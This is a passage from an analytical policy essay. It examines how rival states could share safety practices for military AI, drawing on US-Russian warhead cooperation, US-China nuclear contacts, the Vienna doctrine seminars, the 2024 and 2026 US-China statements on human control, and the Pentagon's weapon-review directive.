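Nobody has shown that WSSX prevented an accident, and doing so would be very hard. Serious warhead accidents are so rare that even a large fall in their probability would be undetectable over ten years. The record does show that the Russian military tried out the monitoring system and adopted parts of it, and that Russian engineers wanted the solvent. German Smirnov, who co-chaired the working group on storage and transport, says that deliveries of railway cars, tools and emergency equipment sped up the destruction of surplus weapons. Some of that equipment may belong to the larger American aid programme of the time, since the people involved did not always distinguish between the two.

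One favourable report suggests that Russian procedures needed less improvement than the Americans had feared. John Ruminer, who led the American delegation to the dismantlement workshop, came home confident that they were as rigorous as his own, including the paperwork. That was worth knowing, but it also means that American advice probably did little to improve them.

Vorontsova concludes that WSSX proved sensitive cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship". This seems too strong. Relations between Moscow and Washington in the 1990s were about as friendly as they have ever been, both presidents backed the work, and it faded as relations cooled. Money also helped. Yuri Barmakov, who ran the Moscow institute, admits that his people's first motives were curiosity and "materialistic interest", because even a modest contract was a great help in those years. A well-funded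 rival would need some other reason to take part.

### Ding's explanation: simple locks and complex ones

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a more general theory in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He compares cases in which the United States could have helped another country make its nuclear weapons safer, and asks why it did so in only some of them. Much of his evidence concerns permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon.

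Safety technology is harder to discuss without revealing details of the weapon when the two are integrated. The early locks were simple enough that between 1961 and 1963 American officials could explain them to the Soviet Union as a concept, which was to put a lock on the weapon and keep the code somewhere else. A competent engineer could build one from that description without telling anyone how his weapon worked. Later locks sit deep inside the weapon so that a thief cannot simply cut around them. To advise on one, an American engineer would have to learn how the foreign weapon arms itself, and his advice would reveal something about how American weapons do.

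Complex technology also depends on tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. In 1995 Freedman asked Lev Ryabev, the deputy atomic energy minister, what worried him most about maintaining Russian warheads without test explosions. "People," Ryabev answered. Warheads change in subtle ways as they age, and he feared that specialists who had never designed or tested one would not recognise a dangerous change. If that kind of judgement is hard to pass on within one institute, a rival will not get it from a manual. The two sets of engineers have to work together, which takes some trust and a common vocabulary.

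So Ding expects states to share simple safety technology with almost anyone, and complex technology only where laboratories already have working ties. His cases fit:

| Recipient | Technology | What the United States did | Laboratory ties | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple locks | Explained the concept | Hardly any | Alarm around the Cuban Missile Crisis |
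| China, 1990–99 | Complex locks | Withheld them | Growing, but limited | Fear of espionage; the Cox Report |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld them | No comparable programme | Treaty limits; fear of risk compensation |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety technology | Discussed it | Strong | Collapse of the Soviet state; American money |

The order of events in Russia supports him. The laboratories worked together before there was an agreement, and White says they "rather forced the issue". But there are only four cases, the sharing state is the same in all of them, and several other factors differ between them. The Russian case is also a weaker example of complex technology than it looks, because the engineers worked mostly on things outside the warhead, under the heading of "external means", and so avoided the problem of integration. Strong ties may have let them discuss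 more than they otherwise could have, but there is little sign that they discussed the kind of locks that the United States kept from China.

### China as the hardest test

China matters most to the argument because American and Chinese weapons scientists had ties. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces them from 1978. In 1988 five scientists from the Chinese weapons programme, including the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos. Two years later an American group of five toured the Lop Nur test site. Their hosts knew that only two of them were full weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence.

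China's request for permissive action links predates the period Ding covers. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with the locks. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. The argument would be stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not count as a nuclear-weapon state.

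By 1994 there was a strong safety argument for going further. Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its warheads safe through careful handling rather than design. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off by accident at a single point. That October, Hecker's hosts at the weapons institute in Mianyang said they would like to work on this sort of built-in safety. If the Los Alamos assessment was right, American help could have done more good in China than it did in Russia.

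It might also have given more away. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, against 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so the Chinese had much more to learn from the Americans than the other way round. Built-in safety is also difficult to separate from better weapons. According to Hecker, Hui Zhang's history of the Chinese programme shows that the last tests, in the 1990s, produced warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer. American help with safety might therefore also have helped China make its warheads lighter and smaller.

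The State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker says most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The supervision went against the advice of Yang Fujia, the Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the contacts. He told Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, but "no mixing". The director at Mianyang could approve a scientific visit himself, but a visit by foreign officials needed approval from higher levels of government. The programme still held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding nuclear material.

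In 1999 the Cox Report, from a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that spies had obtained classified information, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel advised against ending scientific contacts, but they stopped anyway. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos, though he is a former director of the lab and not a neutral judge.

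An attempt to revive the cooperation in 2004 failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese side asked the United States to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The American official in charge of the weapons laboratories could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The report had also humiliated Chinese weapons scientists at home, where even friends and relatives seemed to believe their achievements were stolen, and the general who had set the Chinese conditions would not drop them.

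This history fits Ding's theory but does not confirm it. Ding could point out that the Chinese ties were weaker than the Russian ones, since several hundred Russian specialists had met Americans before the end of 1993. But the Chinese ties were weak partly because Washington limited them, and the Cox Report ended them before anyone could see whether they would lead to work on weapon safety, as Hecker had hoped. Ties between laboratories may well be necessary for sharing complex safety technology, but they are clearly not enough when there is political opposition to sharing it.

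Civilian cooperation was more successful. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker, who has visited China some 40 times, saw lax security at a Beijing nuclear institute in 1994 and says it has changed dramatically since. He is less consistent about the military sites, saying at one point that he does not know how much they adopted and at another that he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all of them.

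Unofficial work continued too. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, helped host another unofficial dialogue near Beijing in July 2026. By then, according to NTI (2026), strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

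China probably gained more from seeing how American laboratories work than from the weapons information Congress feared it would get. Hecker thinks its scientists were mainly interested in how the laboratories recruit people, organise research and keep a weapons programme scientifically alive. China later rebuilt its own programme along similar lines. If Hecker is right, the most valuable leakage was tacit knowledge about institutions, which classification officers would not have thought to restrict and which stays useful after facts about a particular warhead go out of date.

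### What carries over to military AI

Much of the 1994 arrangement would work for AI with few changes. Two governments could start with methods and vocabulary, put their defence ministries on the committee, create a category of material for specialists only, and set a date for review. For the drone from the first section, the equivalent of "external means" would be whatever surrounds the recognition program, such as the checks before launch, the signal that recalls a stray aircraft, or a limit that keeps it from crossing the border. Engineers could discuss all of these without revealing how the program tells a tank from a tractor. Some of these details would be riskier to share than the workings of a warhead's container, which don't help anyone stop the warhead in flight. An enemy who knew how the recall signal works might be able to use it to ground the drones.

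Limits on who sees the material and how they use it would be much weaker for software. A testing program can be copied exactly, and one engineer could pass it to every unit in his army. In Ding's cases, complex technology was of little use without the tacit knowledge of the people who understood it. Software has some of their skill built in, so a complicated testing tool might run on the day it arrives. That makes it easier to share with a rival whose engineers one has never met, but also easier for the rival to use for other purposes. The recipient would still need people with the tacit knowledge to judge which failures matter and how to retrain the model, and it may not have them.

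Integration would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for WSSX, because a drone that makes fewer recognition errors is a better weapon, while a better container doesn't make a warhead more destructive. Few improvements to a recognition program would be as harmless to share as Livermore's solvent.

Military AI also changes much faster than nuclear warheads. The Russians first asked about dismantlement in December 1992, and the workshop on it took place seven and a half years later, in June 2000. The answer was still useful because warheads change so slowly. Developers may retrain and replace a drone's software several times a year, so a consensus committee working at that pace would be approving advice about software no longer in use. Faster change also makes sharing less risky in one respect, because a weakness that the sharer reveals may not be exploitable for long.

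Finally, the 1994 agreement named six weapons laboratories and institutes as its main participants, all working for the two governments. But private firms build much of the AI that armed forces use. They own code and data, they can be sued, and some sell to several countries. Although the agreement's annex assumed that the work would create hardly any significant intellectual property apart from copyrights, questions of liability and intellectual property delayed new contracts after 2005. With private firms, those questions would arise from the start. A committee of ministries could not promise a rival the use of a company's testing software unless the company agreed.

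## Principles and policy documents: briefing a rival on doctrine

Principles and policy are the easiest of the six levels to begin with, because a government can explain its own policy without any company's permission. Rival militaries have already briefed each other on doctrine on a large scale. A state's military doctrine sets out when its forces should fight, for what purpose, with what means and how they should be organised. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, considers doctrine an important means of transparency because other states can learn from it what the forces they see are for.

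Many states already publish their doctrine. A reciprocal briefing also lets each side question the people who wrote the other's doctrine or would have to carry it out.

### The Vienna seminars

On 16 January 1990 senior officers from 35 states began three weeks of meetings in Vienna's Hofburg palace to explain their doctrines to each other. The states belonged to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that included NATO, the Warsaw Pact and the neutral countries. The agenda covered national military policies, forces and budgets, according to the White House press secretary (Fitzwater, 1990). Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first presentation for the United States. The British gave several, a defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

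JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), a collection of foreign press reports translated for the US government, includes an interview with General Anton Slimak, Czechoslovakia's chief of general staff. He said one of his delegation's tasks was to explain that Czechoslovak doctrine was defensive, and he cited military cuts to support the claim. By the end of the year the army would retire 850 tanks, a fifth of its total, along with 51 fighter planes and 165 armoured personnel vehicles. Its tank divisions now had two tank regiments each instead of three. It would call up 90,000 fewer reservists for exercises, and it wanted to give up its river-crossing equipment, which an army needs mostly when it advances.

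Slimak was presenting an unfinished doctrine that the government should have approved in 1989 but was still rewriting after that year's revolution. Preparing for the seminar had at least made the cabinet's inner circle consider the text, which was useful even if nobody in the audience believed it.

Participants said more about the tone of the discussion than about what they had learned. Wlodzimierz Konarski, the Polish ambassador, called it calm and matter-of-fact. His Czechoslovak colleague Ladislav Balcar thought the presence of high-ranking officers had given the exchange a new quality, but said that assessing the results would take time. East Germany's Günter Bühring came closest to naming a lesson, though a political one. He said the two German states could unite only within a wider European settlement. All three were diplomats talking to the press about their own conference, so some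 enthusiasm was to be expected.

Later that year, the states adopted the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), which set a procedure for written questions. After receiving another state's military budget, a government has two months to ask for clarification. The other government must make every effort to answer fully and promptly, and either may pass the questions and answers on to all the other states. If a government asks about unusual troop movements, the state concerned must reply within 48 hours. A government that is still worried can request a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.

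The same document made it easier to check what the generals had said. Each state had to report the structure and main weapons of its forces every year, unit by unit, including tanks and armoured bridge-laying vehicles. If Czechoslovakia had kept its bridging vehicles after Slimak's interview, its neighbours could have asked why.

The seminar's effect on anyone's safety is much harder to judge. While the officers talked, the communist governments of Eastern Europe were falling and Czechoslovakia was negotiating the departure of Soviet troops. In *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, a history for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Lachowski (2004) doubts that such measures led directly to the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and gives the main credit to political change and the peaceful revolutions. The seminar is good evidence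 that opposing militaries can hold such a briefing, but weak evidence that they will do so, or gain much from it, when relations are getting worse.

The states planned a second seminar in Vienna for the spring of 1991. One had certainly taken place by January 1998, when about 350 representatives of 54 armed forces, including more than 30 chiefs of staff, came to what the OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998) calls the third. (The CSCE had become the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or OSCE, in 1995.)

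By the fifth seminar, in 2006, the length had fallen from three weeks to two days. The organisation's secretary general said he was trying to get a focused discussion rather than a series of national presentations, according to the OSCE's *Seminar on Military Doctrine promotes transparency, openness* (2006). He had mixed success, as Russia, which had requested the meeting, used it to criticise NATO's expansion, according to AFP's *Discord At East West Military Doctrine Seminar* (2006). The member states still valued the format enough to order another seminar in an OSCE decision of July 2010. In a later OSCE programme, each session moves quickly from an opening speaker and a panel to discussion with the audience, and participants choose topics for further work in the last one.

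Lachowski finds that confidence-building measures are least effective when the procedure becomes an end in itself or fighting has already started, and most effective when states adapt them in time to new circumstances. Military AI would need far more than five seminars in sixteen years.

### Nuclear posture between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had less success in explaining their nuclear forces to each other. They briefly resumed official nuclear arms talks, but these had stalled by November 2024, and a senior American official publicly criticized China's responsiveness, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China does have a declared doctrine, in which it promises not to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps only a minimal deterrent.

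However, China has not formally described its arsenal. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. In semi-official meetings, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that the policy had not changed and that Western assessments were exaggerated. The academics may have been right, but unlike Slimak's audience, who had been given a figure for tanks, their listeners had no Chinese figures to compare with the policy.

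### Two statements on human control

The United States and China have gone further on a narrower principle. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. An official Chinese summary included the same point. Asia Financial called this the first step of its kind between the two countries on nuclear arms and AI.

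The promise probably required neither side to give up much, since neither had announced any wish to let software launch nuclear weapons. It also covers only the final decision to use the weapons. Software might wrongly identify a radar signal as a missile, or rank the options for a reply, and a president who accepted its advice within minutes would still be making that decision. But the wording is clear about what it covers, and both governments published it.

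The understanding of 19 November 2026 is broader and much less clear. The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in a television interview and gave three different versions of the rule. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI means AI. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

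The Chinese account is different again. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He doesn't mention military decisions there, and he is describing what the countries should do rather than what they agreed. Xi had already said almost the same about AI in general at his September meeting with Trump, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*. The Chinese readout's promise of more cooperation on AI, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, could cover almost anything.

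The Straits Times added that Washington had not yet published its own account of the talks. No written statement includes the understanding, so the closest thing to an official American text is a post on X by Rapid Response 47, a White House account, that repeats Bessent's sentence. Frudd (2026) reproduces the post in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, and quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The White House didn't reply in time to the Epoch Times's request for more detail.

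Bessent may have been paraphrasing loosely. Xi may also have agreed to something in the room that Beijing preferred not to publish, or the two delegations may simply have understood the conversation differently. The public record doesn't settle which. It matters, because Bessent's three versions have quite different consequences for the armed drone from the first section:

| How the drone works | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | Human involvement in starting a "major military operation" |
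|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each shot | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| It fires unless the operator objects within ten seconds | Unclear: is silence involvement? | Allowed, unless a single shot can be "major" | Allowed |
| A commander marks an area and the drone picks targets inside it | Forbidden, unless marking the area is enough | Depends on the scale | Allowed |
| It returns fire by itself when shot at near the border | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |

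The last row should worry both governments most, because a drone that returns fire on its own could start the unintended clash these talks are supposed to prevent. Only the strictest of the three versions clearly rules out such a drone.

### How a briefing on military AI could run

In a proper briefing, the two sides could find out which version each has in mind. It could borrow much from Vienna, with more questions and fewer speeches.

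The two defence ministries would start by agreeing on one list of questions that both will answer, and on the subjects that neither will discuss. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly recommends that each country mark out the areas where cooperation is impossible and then stop enlarging them. That would leave less sensitive subjects open for exchange, and Xiao names AI safety principles as one of them.

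A list for military AI might include these questions:

- Which decisions does your policy reserve for a human, and at what rank?
- Who may waive that rule, for how long, and must that person record the waiver?
- Is a human "involved" if an operator can stop a shot but does not have to approve it?
- What may a weapon do after it loses contact with its operator?
- Do the same rules apply to systems that shoot down incoming missiles, where people may be too slow?
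- May software recommend the use of nuclear weapons, or summarise the warning data for the person who decides?
- How would we recognise that one of your weapons had malfunctioned?

The most useful question is probably who can waive a rule. A rule that only the defence minister can waive will usually hold, but one that any company commander can waive under fire will be dropped as soon as a war starts. Questions about how a weapon gets approved, or how engineers test it, belong to higher levels of sharing.

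Each side would then give the other its prepared written answers in both languages. After a day's break to compare the texts, officers would question each other in person. They could have two months to answer anything they can't answer on the spot, which is the Vienna Document's limit for budget questions. The delegations should include officers who command units that use AI, because a lawyer may know the rule without knowing what happens when the radio link fails. They need few engineers, who would be most likely to give away technical details by accident.

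The sides would also write a shared glossary, starting with words that have already caused trouble, such as "safety". Global Times reports that Xi spoke of AI's "safety risks", while Rediff (2026), also citing Xinhua, reports "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, but English-speaking engineers mostly use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attackers, so an American delegation that prepared for the wrong meaning would bring the wrong experts.

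"SI" is another ambiguous term. Bessent uses it for AI in general, but AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A government that wanted to escape the Shenzhen understanding could say that it covers only superintelligent systems, and that no drone is one.

Two governments can sign the same definition and still read it differently, so definitions alone won't fix this. It would be better to give both delegations the same short cases, such as the four drones in the table, and ask each separately whether each case meets the definition. Wherever their answers differ, the glossary needs another entry. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking. These cases would be a modest start on writing them.

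Finally, each side would brief the other again within a fixed time, perhaps two months, of any change in policy. On 30 September 2026, for instance, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. The plan may be consistent with what Trump and Xi discussed seven weeks later, but Chinese officers would still have good reason to ask how the new command will apply the human-involvement rule, and an American delegation would need an agreed answer before it arrived.

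### What a declaration is worth

One objection to these briefings is that a government can lie in them. A government planning a surprise attack with autonomous weapons has good reason to promise that humans will approve each shot, and it faces no penalty for lying until it is caught. Vague promises are safer for a liar, since almost no conduct clearly breaks them. A false declaration could also do harm if the rival relaxed its guard.

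Honest declarations can also be dangerous, because the more a rival believes that humans control a weapon, the more deliberate an accident looks. Suppose a state has convinced its rival that a human approves every shot its drones fire. If a software fault then causes a drone to fire, the rival will conclude that somebody ordered the attack. A briefing on human control should therefore also admit that the controls can fail, which is why the list includes its last question.

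The formula from the second section needs a small change to capture this. A briefing does not repair any software, so the yearly chance of an accident stays the same. But it may change D, the harm from one accident, by making the rival react more or less calmly. With invented numbers, if the chance is 2% a year and a good briefing cuts D from 1,000 units to 900, the sharer gains 0.02 × 100 × 5 = 10 units over five years. If the briefing makes accidents look deliberate and raises D to 1,100, the sharer loses 10 units instead.

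The main argument for specific declarations is that they give the rival a baseline for judging later conduct. If a military has said that only a general may waive the approval rule, its rival can ask after an incident which general waived it. The answer may be a lie, but it has to fit what the military said before and whatever the rival's intelligence has picked up. A vague statement such as "AI remains under human control" doesn't let the rival ask such a specific question.

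This works less well for AI than it did for tanks, because a rival can't see from across a border whether an operator approved a shot. It could look for indirect signs, though. If a unit has 500 drones in the air and five operators on duty, a claim that people carefully approve every shot is hard to believe. Exercises, training manuals and purchases of communications equipment would offer similar clues. A government that wants its declaration believed could volunteer some of these numbers, as Slimak did with his regiments.

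The case for briefings is stronger when the problem is confusion rather than lying. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders may come to rely on the machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. Each government can fix that in its own army without trusting the other. A scheduled meeting with foreign questioners may finally prompt it to put its rules in writing, as happened with the Czechoslovak cabinet in 1990.

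On balance, the briefing seems worth holding even between governments that distrust each other, as long as neither reduces its defences because of what it hears. A one-line declaration without questions or definitions, which is roughly what Shenzhen produced, is worth much less.

### What leaks

A doctrine briefing gives away little technical detail. The leakage comes from what the answers reveal about plans.

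The question about lost contact is the clearest example. If a state replies that its drones return to base when the radio link fails, the rival learns that jamming the link will make them leave. If it replies that they go on to attack their assigned targets, the rival learns that jamming won't help and that it needs decoys or air defences. Either answer also shows how much jamming the state expects, a planning assumption it might prefer to keep secret.

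The answers that most reassure a rival often reveal the most to it. Slimak also announced that his frontline divisions, air force and air defences would cut the forces they kept ready for action at set deadlines to a third of their existing strength. This made a surprise attack by Czechoslovakia less plausible, but NATO also learned how few of those units would be ready if it attacked first. Slimak could risk saying so because hardly anyone in January 1990 expected such an attack. A state that does fear one will be more careful about what it reveals, so its briefing will be less reassuring.

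Governments also keep some policies unclear on purpose. A state may not want to say whether it would treat the destruction of a drone as seriously as the loss of a crewed aircraft. A rival that is unsure may leave the drones alone. If it learns that the state would only protest, it can shoot them down at little risk. The state might lose the same advantage by explaining exactly when a local commander may let drones fire on their own, since the rival could then escalate to just short of that point.

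Refusing to answer can also reveal information. If a delegation answers six questions but declines the one about nuclear warning software, its rival will draw conclusions. Agreeing in advance on subjects that neither side will discuss helps a little, because neither is then alone in staying silent, but a delegation that pushes hard to exclude a subject reveals something about it. Another option is to let each side decline, say, two questions without giving reasons, and to encourage both to use their two refusals every time, even on questions they could safely answer.

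## Development and review processes

A state that shares its development and review process describes the order of steps from an idea to a weapon in the field, who must approve each step, what evidence they need, and what sends the weapon back to an earlier step. This explains how the army decided that the operator's training, the screen and the recognition program were good enough for combat. A doctrine briefing can establish that an operator must approve every shot, but it doesn't explain that decision.

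The United States publishes an unusually detailed example in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. Breaking Defense, a news site, reported that a 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. It also reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the rewrite, said the directive prohibits no particular weapon and that he wanted people "both inside and outside the Pentagon" to read it the same way. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

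The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by early September) and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so details of the 2023 text may be out of date.

### Which weapons need senior approval

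The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding.

The drone from the first section needs neither approval. Its operator chooses each target, which makes it semi-autonomous. The army must still test it, have lawyers review it, and document why it is exempt.

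Suppose the army now wants a second mode in which, when jamming cuts the radio link, the drone searches an area that a commander has marked and attacks any tanks it finds. The drone would no longer be semi-autonomous, because that requires an operator to select individual targets or a specific group, such as one tank formation. Marking an area isn't enough, and "any tank of this model" is too broad. The drone therefore needs both senior approvals, even though an operator can still control it.

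A drone that returns fire by itself near a border might not need approval from senior officials. The directive exempts weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, provided that they attack only equipment and that an operator can intervene to stop them. It also exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and non-lethal weapons such as jammers used against equipment. These exemptions are reasonable, since a missile may arrive before anyone can approve a shot. But a briefing on the process has to include them, because a rival who hears only that "senior officials approve our autonomous weapons" would be badly misinformed about the drone most likely to start an unintended clash.

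The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises surveillance reports. Targeting software is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, and that it should also cover the software that chooses their targets.

### From requirement to fielding

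The army first writes down what the new mode must do, such as find tanks in daylight over open, snow-free country, despite decoys and netting. These conditions matter later because an approval covers only the kind of use that officials reviewed.

Engineers then produce a preliminary design, which goes to the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials examine the design and the plans because there is no finished weapon to test yet. One requirement is that the drone complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator, so with the link jammed it has to stop.

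If they approve, engineers build the system. Testers try it under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The package then goes to a slightly different group, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

| Subject | Evidence before formal development | Evidence before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A design that allows for it | Demonstration that controls, training and procedures allow for it |
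| Testing | A plan | Results under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | A design that limits their chance and consequences | Safeguards in place, and monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Repair | No separate item | Demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The army may not go ahead without approval, but if the military need is urgent, any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. As the directive is worded, the waiver removes the senior reviews but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

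### After a software update

In its first winter, the drone mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a tank while an operator is flying it. Engineers add winter pictures to the training data and retrain the program. Retraining can also change how the program handles summer pictures, so it may now recognise the tractor but miss tanks it used to find. The directive requires testers to check that an update hasn't degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. If the system can now enter a new operating state, testers may have to test that state separately or even repeat operational tests of the whole weapon.

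The update may also require senior officials to review the autonomous mode again, if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from before, so that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Since that approval was for snow-free country, flying the autonomous mode over snow would probably require both senior reviews again. If the approval had covered all seasons, new tests might be enough. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and a programme manager with a deadline has an incentive to call a change small. Two militaries comparing processes would learn a lot by asking each other which of three invented updates would need new approval.

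AI now also writes some of the updates. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon rules have required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A rival could learn that these records exist without seeing them.

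### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances when they study, develop, or buy it. China and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts legal reviews under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09.

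Lawyers reviewing the drone would ask whether soldiers can use it in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians, and they would need the test results to answer. How often the program mistakes a tractor for a tank is therefore legal as well as engineering evidence. The lawyers might approve the drone for open country but forbid its use over towns.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure for reviewing weapons or oblige states to publish their findings, but several states have described how they organise their reviews. Sweden uses a standing delegation that draws on several professions, while in Britain military lawyers carry out the reviews. Comparing these arrangements could help another state decide whom to involve and when, without revealing what reviewers concluded about any particular weapon.

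A legal review is less useful for preventing the accident that rivals fear most, an unintended war. An army may lawfully attack enemy tanks in wartime, so a drone that recognises them reliably could pass the review and still start a war by crossing a border in peacetime. The American senior review addresses this danger more directly, because officials check whether the weapon stays within its intended time and area.

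### What a comparison with China would need

China has a legal duty as a member of the Protocol, but its membership doesn't show how it carries out that duty. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China separated acceptable autonomous weapons, which stay under human control, from unacceptable ones, which, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Reviewers can apply that standard to a finished weapon, but a foreign officer can't learn from it which Chinese office applies it, at what stage, on what evidence, or whether the office reviews the weapon again after a software update.

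An exchange could begin with those four questions. The United States would reveal very little by going first, since its answers have been on a public website for years. This also weakens its bargaining position, because China can read about the American process without offering anything in return.

### The skeleton and the filling

The structure of a process consists of its stages, the roles of the people involved and the kinds of evidence they examine. The details are what happened or must happen at each stage: the numbers a weapon has to reach, the waivers officials have granted, the shortcuts people take and the time each step needs. Directive 3000.09 consists almost entirely of structure. For instance, it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't specify any thresholds.

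A rival would learn from a threshold how much failure the sharer tolerates in a drone it sends to war. Suppose the drone passes if it mistakes no more than 30 of 100 inflatable decoys for tanks. A rival planning to put out 200 decoys could then expect them to draw at most about 60 attacks, if conditions resemble the test. The threshold reveals less than a test score would, because the drone may perform much better than the threshold requires.

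A timetable for updating an AI system reveals how long a weakness goes unfixed. If retraining takes 21 days, testing 14, legal review 10 and installation in the field 28, an enemy who finds a paint pattern that hides tanks from the system has about 73 days to use it, and may save it for the first day of an offensive.

Waivers reveal which weapons skipped senior review and which needs the military sharing them considers urgent. Testing shortcuts show where the evidence is weak. For example, if testers accept simulated snow because they can't book a winter range, a rival learns that the weapon wasn't tested in real snow and can plan to attack when there is some on the ground.

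Even an outline of the review process gives an enemy a little useful information. The published rules require a new senior review, for example, when the countermeasures that the Pentagon expects change substantially. An enemy could therefore look for countermeasures so unfamiliar that a drone repaired to withstand them would need both approvals again. A waiver would avoid that delay, but the enemy would still have learned which repairs are likely to be slow.

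Governments do not always draw the same line between the outline of a process, which they publish, and the details, which they withhold. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, adding a chapter that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor it. The document is unclassified, but the public can see only the 2018 edition, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That autumn, by contrast, the Pentagon announced that lawyers should generally review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

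How much sharing the outline of a review process improves safety depends on which steps the recipient lacks. An army that already retests every update gains nothing from learning that the Americans do too. But an army that tests a drone once and then retrains it every month could prevent accidents by retesting it after each update, which requires no foreign software. Some of that gain may be lost to risk compensation if a more orderly process encourages the army to field more drones. Several of the 22 practices that came out of unofficial dialogues on testing also concern process.

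### Paper and practice

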